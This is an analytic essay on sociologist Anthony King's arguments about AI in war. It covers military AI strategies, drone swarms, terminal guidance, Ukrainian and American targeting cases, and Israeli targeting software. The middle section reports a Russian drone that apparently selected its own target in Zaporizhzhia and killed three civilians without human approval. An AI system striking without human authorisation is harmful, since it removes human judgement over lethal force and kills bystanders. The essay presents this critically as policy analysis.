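# Anthony King on autonomous warfare and the military-tech complex

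## King's career, his central claim and the strategy documents behind it

Anthony King is a British sociologist of the armed forces and the director of the Strategy and Security Institute at the University of Exeter. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) he argues that artificial intelligence will not replace soldiers or their commanders. Armed forces use AI mostly to process more data than people could read, and King expects this to continue. He thinks the larger change is happening inside headquarters, where civilian programmers and data scientists now work next to officers. He attributes this change to an alliance between armed forces and technology companies, which he calls the military-tech complex.

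Most of the writers King answers worry about machines that kill on their own. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave a BBC Reith Lecture on AI and war that featured a jar-sized quadcopter carrying an explosive device, as King recounts in *AI At War* (2023). King does not dismiss such weapons, but he complains that scholars have given them far too much attention and the software that armies already rely on far too little.

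### From infantry cohesion to AI

According to the University of Exeter, King has degrees from Cambridge, Michigan and Salford. Before turning to AI, he studied how soldiers and officers manage to act together. His earlier books include a trilogy on military change: *The Transformation of Europe's Armed Forces* (2011), *The Combat Soldier* (2013), on infantry tactics and cohesion, and *Command* (2019), on the generals who run divisions. *Urban Warfare in the Twenty-First Century* followed in 2021. His view of AI broadly follows from those books. He treats fighting as something organised groups do, and equipment as something they have to learn to use.

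He has also worked inside the institutions he writes about. According to the University of Exeter, he was invited in 2008 to contribute to Britain's new counter-insurgency doctrine. In 2009–10 he was one of General Carter's special advisers at the regional headquarters in Kandahar, according to his author's note on Fifteen Eighty Four, a Cambridge University Press blog. That background probably helps explain why so many officers were willing to talk to him about AI. It may also incline him to see the headquarters as the place where wars change.

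King held the Chair of War Studies at Warwick when *AI At War* appeared in April 2023. The University of Exeter announced his new post that November, and he published his two academic articles on the subject from there in 2024. One of them, *Robot Wars* (2024), which is about drone swarms, went online in March 2024, but King had submitted it to the *Journal of Strategic Studies* a year earlier. Princeton University Press published his book in August 2025. So the core of the argument was in place by spring 2023, nearly two and a half years before the book and before much of the drone warfare by which readers will now judge it.

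### The claim, its terms and its time limit

King makes three claims. Armed forces use AI for intelligence, planning, cyber operations and above all targeting, which means finding, identifying and ranking targets and assigning weapons to them. People keep command and do most of the fighting. To benefit from AI, armed forces have to reorganise themselves around technology companies, because those companies have the software, computing power and experts. One of these claims could be wrong and the others right. For example, an army could rely heavily on commercial software firms, as King expects, and still deploy weapons that choose their own targets, which he does not expect on any large scale.

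An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human choosing each one. The cheap first-person-view drones now widespread on the front in Ukraine are not autonomous while a pilot steers them by video. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm. A decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes options or targets while a person decides. The reviewer in Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) interprets King as seeing decision-support systems rather than a fully automated army.

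King calls machine learning "second-generation AI". Earlier AI, from the 1950s on, used symbols and rules that programmers wrote by hand, and it was of little use in the real world. Since the late 1990s, programmers have instead fed large amounts of data through neural networks, which are webs of simple calculations connected by numerical weights. The program repeatedly adjusts these weights until its outputs fit the data. The resulting statistical model can estimate how likely it is that a shape in a video frame is a truck, but it cannot determine what trucks are for or why this one has stopped outside a school. King is sceptical about machines in combat largely because such programs find correlations without recognising causes or intentions, and because a small change in their surroundings can make them useless.

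King limits his thesis to the near future. Kaushik Roy, a historian at Jadavpur University, writes in StrategyPage's *Book Review* that King is interested in the next five years, but King himself gives a longer period. In *Digital Targeting* (2024), the other of his two academic articles, he offers his cases as a guide to "the near future of the next decade", and in the opening chapter of the book he asks how AI might change war over the next ten years. Counting from the book's publication, Roy's period ends in 2030 and King's in 2035.

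King also qualifies his claim about that period. He accepts that autonomous platforms will very likely play a greater role "eventually", and he says that lethal autonomy is not the *primary* military use of AI, which allows for some use of it. One autonomous strike therefore doesn't refute him. He would be wrong if autonomous weapons did a large share of the killing before the mid-2030s, or if software made command decisions in a real campaign.

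King's view of evidence makes it awkward for him to forecast at all. In *Digital Targeting* he borrows from David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who held that we never observe causes, only things that have regularly gone together in the past. King concludes that nobody has evidence about the future and that scholars who foresee drone swarms are speculating. That is fair, but the same reasoning counts against anyone who foresees that swarms will *not* take over. King mostly uses Hume as a reason to look at what armies have done so far. That is a sensible rule of method, but it doesn't support the flat statement, in the publisher's summary of the book, that AI "is not going to replace human commanders and combatants".

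### Whom King asked

The book draws on interviews, official strategies and recent operations, including Israeli targeting in Gaza and American support for Ukraine. Alnajar, in the *Journal of Peace Research*, counts 126 interviewees across defence, government, think tanks and the technology industry in the US, the UK and Israel. King's acknowledgements give the same number, but Jacobin's reviewer gives 123.

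The difference matters less than who these people are. They know first-hand what the software does in a headquarters, which few outsiders do, so they are about the best witnesses available on that subject. They are less disinterested about who is really in charge. Officers have every reason to say that officers still make the decisions, and software engineers have every reason to say that the software is no good without engineers. Both may be right, but King's conclusion is the one that both groups would like to hear.

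The bigger gap in King's evidence is geographical. He picked the three countries partly because he could get access to their armed forces, which he could not easily do in Russia or China, and he acknowledges that his evidence is not comprehensive. He does report two public Chinese displays from 2017, a formation of 1,000 drones at the Guangzhou air show and a swarm of 119 fixed-wing drones flown by a Chinese state electronics company. But he has no Chinese equivalent of his British and American officers who could tell him whether the People's Liberation Army means to fight that way. When King writes "the armed forces", he is usually generalising from three friendly states with close ties to the American software industry. If a rival power chose autonomy over data, he would be unlikely to learn of it from his interviews.

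### What the strategies of 2021 put first

Armed forces about to automate combat would probably say so in their plans, so King read the AI strategies of the US, the UK and NATO. He found that the strategies emphasize data more than anything else.

King's best evidence comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American expert body led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary. In their final report, from 2021, the commissioners wrote that perhaps no national security function was "better suited for AI adoption than intelligence tradecraft and analysis". They described machines that would sift data from every source, translate it, merge it, find connections and pass the results to analysts. The intelligence agencies would first automate the work within each discipline, such as satellite imagery or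 intercepted signals, and then join the disciplines into one continuous stream. In war, the commissioners expected many uses of AI to "complement, rather than supplant the role of humans". This is close to King's own position, and it comes from people with no obvious motive to play down robots. Work had once said, in a remark King quotes, that it would be shameful if the first "person" through a breach in ten years' time were not a robot.

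The British evidence is weaker than King makes it look. He relies on the Ministry of Defence's Data Strategy for Defence of September 2021, in which officials called data "an enduring strategic asset", complained that contracts, technology and habits kept it in separate silos, and proposed a single pool that algorithms could search at once. But a data strategy will put data first whatever other officials are planning for drones. Other British plans from the same year read differently. The United Nations Association in Britain (UNA-UK, 2021), which was campaigning against AI weapons, quoted the government's intention to "accelerate adoption" of AI, including autonomous technology, "across the full spectrum" of the forces' activities.

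Even the data strategy itself includes a swarm, in a passage from Boris Johnson, then prime minister, who imagined a soldier in hostile territory. Sensors on satellites or drones detect an ambush ahead, AI works out the best response, and the soldier can choose to call in an air strike, order a swarm attack by drones, or paralyse the enemy with cyber weapons. King is right that none of this works without the data. The software is also a decision-support system, since the soldier makes the choice. Johnson did not say what happens after the soldier orders the swarm, or whether anyone then approves each target.

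NATO's strategy, which the alliance published in summary form in October 2021, is the least informative, and King himself calls it anodyne. It consists largely of six principles for responsible use, such as lawfulness, reliability and reducing bias, and a call for secure data infrastructure. It does not mention targeting. King infers from NATO's emphasis on responsibility that targeting will be a major use, but one could just as easily infer autonomous weapons from the same emphasis.

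All three documents also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. King does cite one later paper. The British defence command paper of 2023 praised Ukraine's targeting software and, in the same passage, called "increasing automation and autonomy" vital. He concedes that there is "always a major gap between policy and practice", and turns to case studies for that reason. The strategies are good evidence that Western planners in 2021 wanted better intelligence first, but they tell us little about what the same planners would want after watching several years of drone warfare.

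### The 2025 Strategic Defence Review and after

In June 2025 the British government published a Strategic Defence Review by three outside experts under Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary and NATO secretary general. The review recommended "a shift towards greater use of autonomy and Artificial Intelligence" in the conventional forces (quoted in Atlas Institute, 2025). Schwarz notes in *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military* that the stated ambition was to make those forces "ten times more lethal". The plans included £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would let every service see the same intelligence, so that a ship's radar might find a target for an army battery to hit. King says armies want this sort of project, but the review emphasised autonomy much more than the documents he had relied on.

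King answered the same month with *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare* (2025), an article for The Conversation. He agreed with the reviewers that remote systems were becoming more important and that forces should use AI to understand the battlefield, plan and target. But he thought they "vastly" exaggerated what AI and autonomy could do. He objected most to their calling the number of people and platforms an outdated measure of strength. He replied that true autonomy is still rare in combat and will remain so, and that even a working swarm would need programmers and operators behind the front.

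His main point was about troop numbers. Ukraine had about 300,000 soldiers in its frontline combat forces and had suffered nearly 500,000 casualties. Russia had about 400,000 soldiers in Ukraine and had suffered about 800,000 casualties. Britain proposed to keep its regular forces at 136,000, including 73,000 in the army. King suspected wishful thinking, with technology replacing soldiers whom no government wanted to pay for.

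King has a strong case on troop numbers, but it does little to settle the argument about autonomy, because an army can be too small and also have weapons that choose their own targets. The article also exposes a problem with his use of official documents. In 2024 he cited strategies as a sign of where armed forces were heading. In 2025, when he disagreed with the direction a strategy set, he treated it as a mistake by people "mesmerised by the prospect of new technology". He may well be right both times, but in that case his argument rests on his own judgement of the technology, and the strategies add little to it.

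British policy has since moved further towards autonomy. The Defence Investment Plan of 2026 sets aside over $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that makes Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its military AI on battlefield data. In September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. King could fairly claim that the Ukrainian agreement supports his view, since Britain wanted it for the data. But footage used to train a headquarters program to find tanks can also be used to train a drone to find them, so an army that collects more of this data has less need to choose between King's priority and robots.

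The planners have also promised swarms. Robert Tollast's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, quotes the plan's pledge to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". Tollast points out that today's technology is mostly one operator directing many vehicles, and that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. This supports King so far, but Tollast warns against reading too much into it. He cites a 2007 study which predicted that nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles at once, even with perfect autonomous systems, and writes that the figure is now 100 drones.

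## Arguments from how AI works and from military history

King thinks autonomous weapons will achieve less than their supporters expect. He bases this on how machine learning works and on the history of land battles. In *Robot Wars*, his main statement of the case, he argues that other scholars overestimate what autonomous drone swarms can do, underestimate how much swarms would depend on other weapons, and presume that autonomous weapons will favour the attacker. Someone who expects swarms to work still has to answer the last two points.

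### The writers King opposes

In his BBC lecture, Stuart Russell worried about scale. If nobody has to fly each drone, a few people could release enough of them to kill "all the males in a city between 16 and 60", an example King quotes, and leave the buildings standing. The drones would not need clever coordination, because each one would only have to find a person. Much of what King says about swarms therefore doesn't address Russell's argument.

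Two of the others are closer to King than he suggests. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, argues in *I, Warbot* (2021) that machines will be formidable in combat but limited as strategists, so he and King largely agree about generals. Christian Brose, a former staff director of the US Senate Armed Services Committee, argues in *The Kill Chain* (2020) that America relies on small numbers of expensive ships and aircraft, which China could find and destroy. He favours many cheap, expendable and increasingly autonomous machines, with software that quickly passes targeting data from sensors to weapons. King shares his enthusiasm for the software but is sceptical about the machines.

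King says that Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, changed his mind. According to King, Scharre argued in *Army of None* that AI would inevitably lead to lethal autonomy, then retreated from that view in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which is about the contest between America and China for data, computing power, talent and institutions. But in the sentence King quotes from the earlier book, Scharre writes only that machines "may make life and death decisions". Scharre was warning of a possibility, and he could write about another subject without withdrawing that warning.

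Not everyone thinks scholars have exaggerated. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, complains that armed forces and arms companies play down the dangers of autonomous weapons by presenting them as precise and clean.

### Brittleness and the swarm demonstrations

King calls machine-learning software brittle because it is reliable only when new scenes resemble those in its training data. For example, a drone trained on footage of tanks crossing open fields in summer may not recognize a tank parked in a snowy courtyard with a metal cage welded over it, though any soldier would. It may also label a tractor a tank with high confidence.

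More training examples would help, but King also claims that nobody can get the right ones for urban combat. Every battle has different streets, civilians mix with fighters, and the enemy changes his behaviour to fool the other side. In 2023 King could see no "obvious data on which to train a drone swarm reliably" for such a fluid situation.

King doesn't think the well-known drone demonstrations resolve this. He recounts that in October 2016 the US Department of Defense flew 103 Perdix microdrones, which it credited with collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing". A Chinese flight of 119 fixed-wing drones followed in 2017. More recently, soldiers at Fort Irwin, the US Army's desert training centre in California, sent 97 drones against a designated target, but they had programmed the flight in advance. King calls the settings of such displays contrived and controlled,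 and he is right that none of them involved finding a hidden enemy among civilians. But most weapons tests look contrived, so this doesn't show how quickly engineers could get from the demonstration to the battlefield.

King's use of Hume casts doubt on his own forecast, and it also creates a problem for his contrast between soldiers and drones. If, as Hume held, people never observe causes either, then a drone's inability to observe them does not distinguish it from a soldier. King needs the more modest claim that a soldier in a street draws on a lifetime of varied experience, while a drone draws only on its training data. That seems true, but it is a difference of degree, and engineers can reduce it.

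### Driverless cars, battlefield footage and terminal guidance

To show how badly machines cope with the real world, King cited a 2014 article on the obstacles facing Google's self-driving car and a 2016 report on the first crash it caused. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now carries paying passengers in several American cities without a driver. In his book, King still concluded from the commercial record that AI would augment people rather than fully automate their work. Driverless taxis are at least one large exception. They are a limited guide to war, though, because other drivers don't try to deceive the car, and a car that can't interpret its surroundings can usually stop.

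General-purpose AI models have moved even further from King's description. The best models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, including many unlike anything in their training, so it is no longer true of AI in general that "even the tiniest change" makes it useless. But these models run in data centres, and a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the small computer it carries. Headquarters will therefore probably benefit from this progress before drones do. That fits King's priorities but makes his confidence about human commanders harder to justify.

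The lack of training data is also less of an obstacle than it was. Kirichenko (2025) reports that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit, has collected 2 million hours of battlefield video since 2022 from more than 15,000 drone crews. Developers use it to train models to spot targets and judge the effects of weapons. King's point about cities still partly holds, because a drone won't learn to tell a fighter from a resident in a stairwell from footage of vehicles and trenches. Brittleness was also a problem at the front. The head of a Ukrainian robotics firm told Kirichenko that poorly trained drone kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed.

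Terminal guidance has worked. A pilot flies the drone by video, finds a target and locks on to it. The radio link often fails near the ground, because of jamming or because hills and buildings block the signal, and an ordinary drone is then likely to miss. With terminal guidance, software follows the chosen patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. A brittle technology can do this because it only has to track a tank for a few seconds, without understanding what a tank is.

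Kirichenko writes that the software raises hit rates from 30–50% to around 80%. If that is right, ten hits would take 12 or 13 drones instead of 20 to 33. One Ukrainian developer told him that the software can cost as little as $25 per drone. But Kirichenko gives no source for the hit rates and doesn't say which drones or conditions they cover, so they are best read as a rough indication. A person still chooses the target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, as late as August 2026 armed forces had used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack.

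### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

That investigation was about one of the Russian drones that attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The attack killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian experts concluded that AI alone had guided the drone responsible. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

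It is thought that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, and that near the end it picked its own target, such as a propane tank, which its developers had trained it to recognise. It hit a wall and exploded before reaching the target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

According to Meduza, investigators found cameras in the wreckage but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six drones had flown together, and none had transmitted a radio signal. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The minicomputer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used to navigate and read its code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone would attack.

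The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a simple missile flying to fixed coordinates could show the same signs. The claim that the drone *chose* a target rests mainly on what Ukrainian experts say they found in the code. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising such a strike. Still, the account is detailed and plausible, and it is unlikely to be wrong about the basic design.

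The day after the report, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross, jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", the targeting of humans by machines, and urged states to start negotiating binding rules. PBS noted that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed the use of such weapons in battle, and UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* calls the reports unconfirmed. But Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross said at the same briefing that weapons which select and engage targets without further human intervention already exist. *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* (Hauschild, 2026) reports that in early September 128 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed to a non-binding text that could lead to a treaty.

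Ukraine may have killed people this way two years earlier. Tyson's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes a drone maker on a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front and then switched to a "Terminator" mode: "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The evidence is weaker than that claim. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) describes a one-off trial, after which piloted drones found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The makers inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them.

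King's book and his article on the British defence review both appeared about a year before the Zaporizhzhia strike. The strike counts against his technical argument, though one such attack doesn't overturn his forecast. King is right that the software is unreliable, since a propane tank has a standard shape and isn't concealed, yet the drone flew into a wall and killed bystanders. But he reasons as if unreliability will keep such weapons off the battlefield, which is true only for armies that care about hitting the wrong target. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. An army willing to do so anyway can use a much cruder machine than the British and American officers King interviewed would accept.

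Moffett nevertheless agrees with King about priorities. He thinks AI that helps people in headquarters decide what to strike has so far been deadlier for civilians than killer robots.

### Whether anyone has a swarm

The six drones over Zaporizhzhia were probably not a swarm. Drones that send no radio signals can hardly coordinate, except perhaps by sight, and nobody has reported that these did. Each seems to have followed its own instructions. The strike therefore does little to refute King's claim that scholars overestimate swarms, but it supports Russell, whose argument doesn't depend on drones cooperating.

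Small swarms exist. Ukrainian units have used software from Swarmer, an American startup, that lets a few drones determine which will attack first and when after an operator sets the target. One officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times. Unlike the demonstrations King discusses, this is real coordination in combat, but a person still decides what to attack.

Hauschild cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which judged in 2025 that swarming was at the stage of "small-scale experiments". A Ukrainian defence source also told him that large AI-enabled swarms were not currently achievable. Tollast, writing for RUSI, thinks the focus on full autonomy distracts from nearer gains. For example, one operator could launch a salvo of drones that reroute themselves or return when they meet jamming. If he is right, King and his opponents both use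 too high a standard when they measure progress against full autonomy.

### Other weapons and the advantage of the defender

King's second point is that drones need support from other forces. He cites the 2008 battle of Sadr City in Baghdad, where American forces used drones and helicopters to hunt the militia's rocket teams but also needed tanks and infantry to protect the engineers building a concrete wall across the district. Attacks on the wall drew the militia into the open. King also cites Severodonetsk, which Ukraine abandoned in June 2022 under massed Russian artillery fire.

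Drones have become much more important since then. According to Kirichenko, they now cause roughly 70–80% of battlefield casualties in Ukraine. This contradicts any prediction from King's cases that artillery would keep doing most of the killing, but his actual claim, that drones depend on other weapons, has held up better. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* points out that Ukraine inflicted its most devastating defeats on Russia in the first two years of the war, with massed artillery, anti-tank missiles and motivated infantry. Ukraine turned to drones partly out of necessity, and Russian forces have continued to advance slowly despite huge casualties.

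In discussing attack and defence, King draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who held that defence is the stronger form of war. He also draws on work by Antonio Calcara and colleagues, who see air warfare as a continuing contest between hiding and finding. Better drones help the finder until the other side learns to hide from them or shoot them down. King also cites Mosul in 2016–17, where Islamic State defended the city partly by dropping grenades from small commercial drones on the advancing Iraqi troops.

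This part of *Robot Wars* has held up best. Attackers have to move, and drones can easily spot moving troops. David Petraeus, the retired American general and former CIA director, described the Ukrainian front to Hauschild as a "death zone" in which soldiers have to stay underground to survive. The Australian Army Research Centre likewise finds that drones have made manoeuvre more dangerous, though armies still need it.

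Petraeus himself thinks swarms could reverse this. He says defenders can now bring down 90% of drones, but there is "no defence" against a swarm. He argues that the need for pilots limits how many drones an army can put in the air, so removing them could overwhelm any air defence. That is possible, but the defender could launch swarms too, and the attacker's forces would still be the ones in the open. King's argument about the defender is much stronger for infantry crossing a field than for raids on parked aircraft. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airfields and, in Kirichenko's account, damaged 34% of Russia's long-range bombers, partly with the help of AI targeting.

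### Prediction, judgement and command

King's claim that machines won't replace commanders relies on a distinction that the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay draw between prediction and judgement. Prediction means using data to fill in missing information, while judgement means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. AI makes prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes human judgement more valuable.

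Suppose software predicts an 80% chance that a truck near a bridge is carrying ammunition and a 20% chance that it is carrying a family. A commander values destroying the ammunition at 10, in arbitrary units, and counts killing the family as a loss of 30. The expected value of a strike is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the commander fires. Another commander counts killing the family as a loss of 60. The expected value is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so this commander does not fire. Better software can change the decision, since at 90% certainty the second commander would fire too. But more drone footage cannot determine whether the right figure is 30 or 60. That depends on the law, on what the war is for, and perhaps on whether ceasefire talks begin tomorrow.

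The distinction is not enough to support King's argument. A commander can set the number once and let a machine apply it a thousand times, so that a human has made the judgement but nobody considers whether to attack a particular truck. Something like that seems to have happened in Zaporizhzhia, where somebody had decided beforehand that a propane tank was worth attacking, regardless of who was near it. Goldfarb and Lindsay give a good reason to think that values have to come from people, but a weaker one to think that people will approve each strike.

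King's case is stronger for generals, whose decisions mix military and political considerations and seldom repeat. He points out that the managers of Google and Amazon, who have more data than anyone, don't expect an algorithm to make their strategic decisions. But he wrote that in 2023, and executives have a personal stake in whether software could replace them.

In his book, King compares AI in planning to "a new form of military cartography". The comparison fits Torch well, a battle-management system from the Israeli company Elbit that gives commanders a shared digital picture of the battlefield but leaves them to decide where to go. It fits less well with Hermes, a language model that officers have tried out for staff work. A language model can describe the ground, but it can also draft a plan, which a tired staff may simply adopt.

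Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has discussed "minotaur warfare" with Kirichenko, in which AI would direct ground patrols, aerial dogfights and naval engagements, and give orders to people as well as machines. Lushenko thinks armies would have to change their structure radically to fight this way. The drones over Zaporizhzhia and Swarmer's small groups are far from this, because people had already decided where to send them and what to attack.

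## Case studies of AI in intelligence and targeting

King's *Digital Targeting* examines two operations. In 2020, British soldiers in Liverpool used data to decide where to put COVID tests. In 2022, an American headquarters in Germany helped Ukraine find Russian command posts. His book adds Israeli targeting in Gaza. The American attack on Iran in 2026 came after the book, so it tests his argument on a case he could not have chosen to suit it.

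### COVID testing in Liverpool

In November 2020 Liverpool began offering tests to everyone who lived or worked in the city, with or without symptoms. Civilians ran the programme but didn't have enough staff, so the Ministry of Defence sent 8 Engineer Brigade, about 2,000 soldiers under Brigadier Joe Fossey. Fossey had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he told King that he began by looking for the virus as he would have looked for the Taliban.

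The brigade put its first test sites wherever the council already had access, which one officer called "a bit of a knee-jerk reaction". A captain and a staff sergeant in the brigade's two-person mapping cell then developed a better method. They started with population density and added test results from a health-data system that the university and the NHS had built that summer, covering 2.7 million residents. The brigade saw only totals, without names. The cell also used measurements of the virus in waste water, which revealed infections among people who had never taken a test, although some districts had none.

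The cell then drew a "neglect map" of the people who had gone longest without a test site within 15 minutes' walk. The early sites had mostly served "the worried well and the affluent", while infections were concentrated in poor, crowded districts. Few people there had cars, and many avoided tests because a positive result meant staying home from work.

The brigade wanted mobile sites within 800 metres of people's homes. Because people walk along streets rather than in straight lines, the cell used Manhattan distance, which adds up the two legs of a route on a grid. For example, a site 500 metres east and 500 metres north of a house is about 707 metres away in a straight line but 1,000 metres away on foot, which is over the limit.

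The Liverpool case is a good example of an army using data, but barely an example of AI. King concedes that the brigade "did not routinely employ machine learning", and he calls the health-data system "AI-automated" without explaining what the AI did. The case is also only loosely comparable to war. An enemy may plant false evidence, which a virus doesn't do. Mistakes in war are also more serious, since a strike on a badly chosen target can kill a family, while a badly placed test site wastes a day's work. King himself says it would be an "evidential leap" to go straight from Liverpool to a military operation.

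King's figures for the results contradict each other. He first writes that infection rates fell "to around a fifth" and hospitalisation "to around a quarter", which would be drops of about 80% and 75%. Four pages later he has cases down by 20% and hospitalisations by 43%, citing the same University of Liverpool web page both times. He probably wrote "to" where he meant "by". The published evaluation explains the two hospital figures. Xingna Zhang and colleagues, in the BMJ in 2022, compared Liverpool with a weighted mix of similar areas. They estimated that mass testing cut admissions by 43% in the first month, when the soldiers were helping, and by 25% over the whole period to early January. These estimates cover mass testing as a whole, so they don't show how much the better siting added.

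### How American intelligence reached Ukrainian gunners

The second case involves real military targets. In February 2022 more than 300 people from the headquarters of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, under Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, moved from North Carolina to Wiesbaden in Germany. In *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, Jones (2026) describes the intelligence centre that developed there over the following months. American and allied officers combined intelligence from many sources, ranked targets and passed Russian positions to Ukraine.

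King describes the method as triangulation. An army headquarters can be traced through its radio traffic, vehicles and antennas visible from space, and photographs that soldiers post online. For example, an intercepted call might place a Russian headquarters within a few square kilometres, where satellite images show ten farms. If fresh vehicle tracks lead to only one of them, and a soldier has posted a picture of its barn, the analysts have probably found the headquarters. Each clue would be weak alone, and there are far too many images and messages for people to search by hand.

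According to King, the corps did this with software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Much of the operation is secret, so he writes only of what the corps "seems" to have done and used. His main source on the software is a December 2022 column by David Ignatius of the Washington Post, who had watched a smaller version in use in Kyiv.

According to The New York Times (2025), the Ukrainians received only lists of coordinates on a secure cloud, sorted by priority, with no explanation of how the Americans had found them. Jones writes that the Americans tested this process in May 2022 on a single stationary target and were soon supplying several targets in one battle. Later, the Americans also reviewed Ukraine's target lists for HIMARS, a truck-mounted American rocket launcher, and advised on where to place the launchers and when to fire.

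### The strike near Izium

King's main example is a Ukrainian strike on a Russian headquarters in the village of Zabavne, near the city of Izium. In his account, artillery, "probably" HIMARS, destroyed the headquarters on 1 May 2022 while General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, was visiting. The strike killed Major General Andrei Simonov and about twenty staff officers. King also says, without giving a source, that shrapnel pierced Gerasimov's thigh. He thinks American targeting probably led to the strike.

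Part of this is certainly wrong, because Ukraine didn't yet have HIMARS. Its defence minister announced the first delivery on 23 June, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *First shipment of the American HIMARS multiple-launch rocket systems* (2022).

The rest conflicts with what officials told the New York Times at the time. According to the Moscow Times' summary of that report, *Russian Army General Gerasimov Visited East Ukraine Frontline* (2022), Ukraine hit a school in Izium itself on the evening of Saturday 30 April, after Gerasimov had left for Russia. The founder of the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of Russian military bloggers, also cited a source who said that Gerasimov had boarded his flight "alive and healthy". A Ukrainian official told the New York Times that Ukraine targeted the school because it was an important base, and that the attack wasn't aimed specifically at Gerasimov,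 according to the Washington Examiner's *Top Russian general narrowly escapes Ukrainian attack that killed 200* (2022).

A later Times report is more damaging to King's argument. Euromaidan Press' *US warned Ukraine against killing Russian top general Gerasimov* reports that American officials learned of the visit in advance and hid it from the Ukrainians, fearing that killing him could start a war between Russia and the United States. The Ukrainians found out anyway. After checking with the White House, the Americans asked them not to attack, but Ukraine had already launched the strike. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Security Service almost killed Russian Chief of Staff Gerasimov* (2023), The Washington Post credited the near miss to intelligence obtained by Ukraine's own security service, which the CIA had spent years building up.

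Neither the War College study nor the Pentagon's denial settles the matter. In the study, Jones writes that the White House barred officers from sharing the locations of senior Russian leaders such as the chief of the armed forces. That fits the Times version, but Jones cites the Times for it, so it is not independent confirmation, and his account of that spring leaves out the Izium strike. The Pentagon's spokesman said on 5 May that the United States did not provide the locations of senior military leaders, according to Good Morning America (2022). But American officers in Europe had settled on calling Russian positions "points of interest" partly so that they could truthfully deny passing on targets.

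American officials had good reason to distance themselves from an attempt on Gerasimov's life, so their anonymous accounts deserve some suspicion too. They are still better evidence than King's account, which names the wrong weapon and reports a wound without a source. The Taipei Times (2022), citing the New York Times, reported that the United States had given Ukraine details of Russia's mobile headquarters. Americans may therefore have played a smaller role, helping Ukraine find the headquarters while trying not to reveal that Gerasimov was there.

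### What survives without Gerasimov

King had a better example available. In mid-2022, according to The New York Times, Ukraine used American intelligence to fire rockets at the headquarters of Russia's 58th Combined Arms Army in the Kherson region, killing generals and staff officers. The Russians moved the headquarters, the Americans found it, and the Ukrainians destroyed it again. This happened repeatedly, which makes it much stronger evidence of a working system than a single strike would be.

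There is also good evidence that people made the decisions, though not always the people King has in mind. In April 2022, Jones writes, American naval officers on a routine call identified a ship in the Black Sea as the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The Ukrainians acknowledged the information and soon sank the ship. The Americans, who had supplied the data but had no control over the decision, had not known of the plan and were alarmed.

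AI's contribution is much harder to determine. The Times credits a "vast American intelligence-collection effort", which includes satellites, intercepts and many analysts. Jones notes that the CIA alone had 137 AI pilot projects in 2017, but he doesn't connect any of them with a particular strike. Some targets may not have required AI, since American officials told the Times that Russian generals had given themselves away by standing near antennas. King has shown that data-rich intelligence made Ukrainian fire deadlier. His stronger claim, that AI made the difference, rests mostly on Ignatius and on his own inferences.

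### Gospel, Lavender and approval in name only

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used software called Gospel to recommend buildings to strike and software called Lavender to mark individuals as suspected militants. King treats Israeli targeting as another case of decision support. Jon Lindsay, whose distinction between prediction and judgement King borrows, also classifies both systems as decision support in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026).

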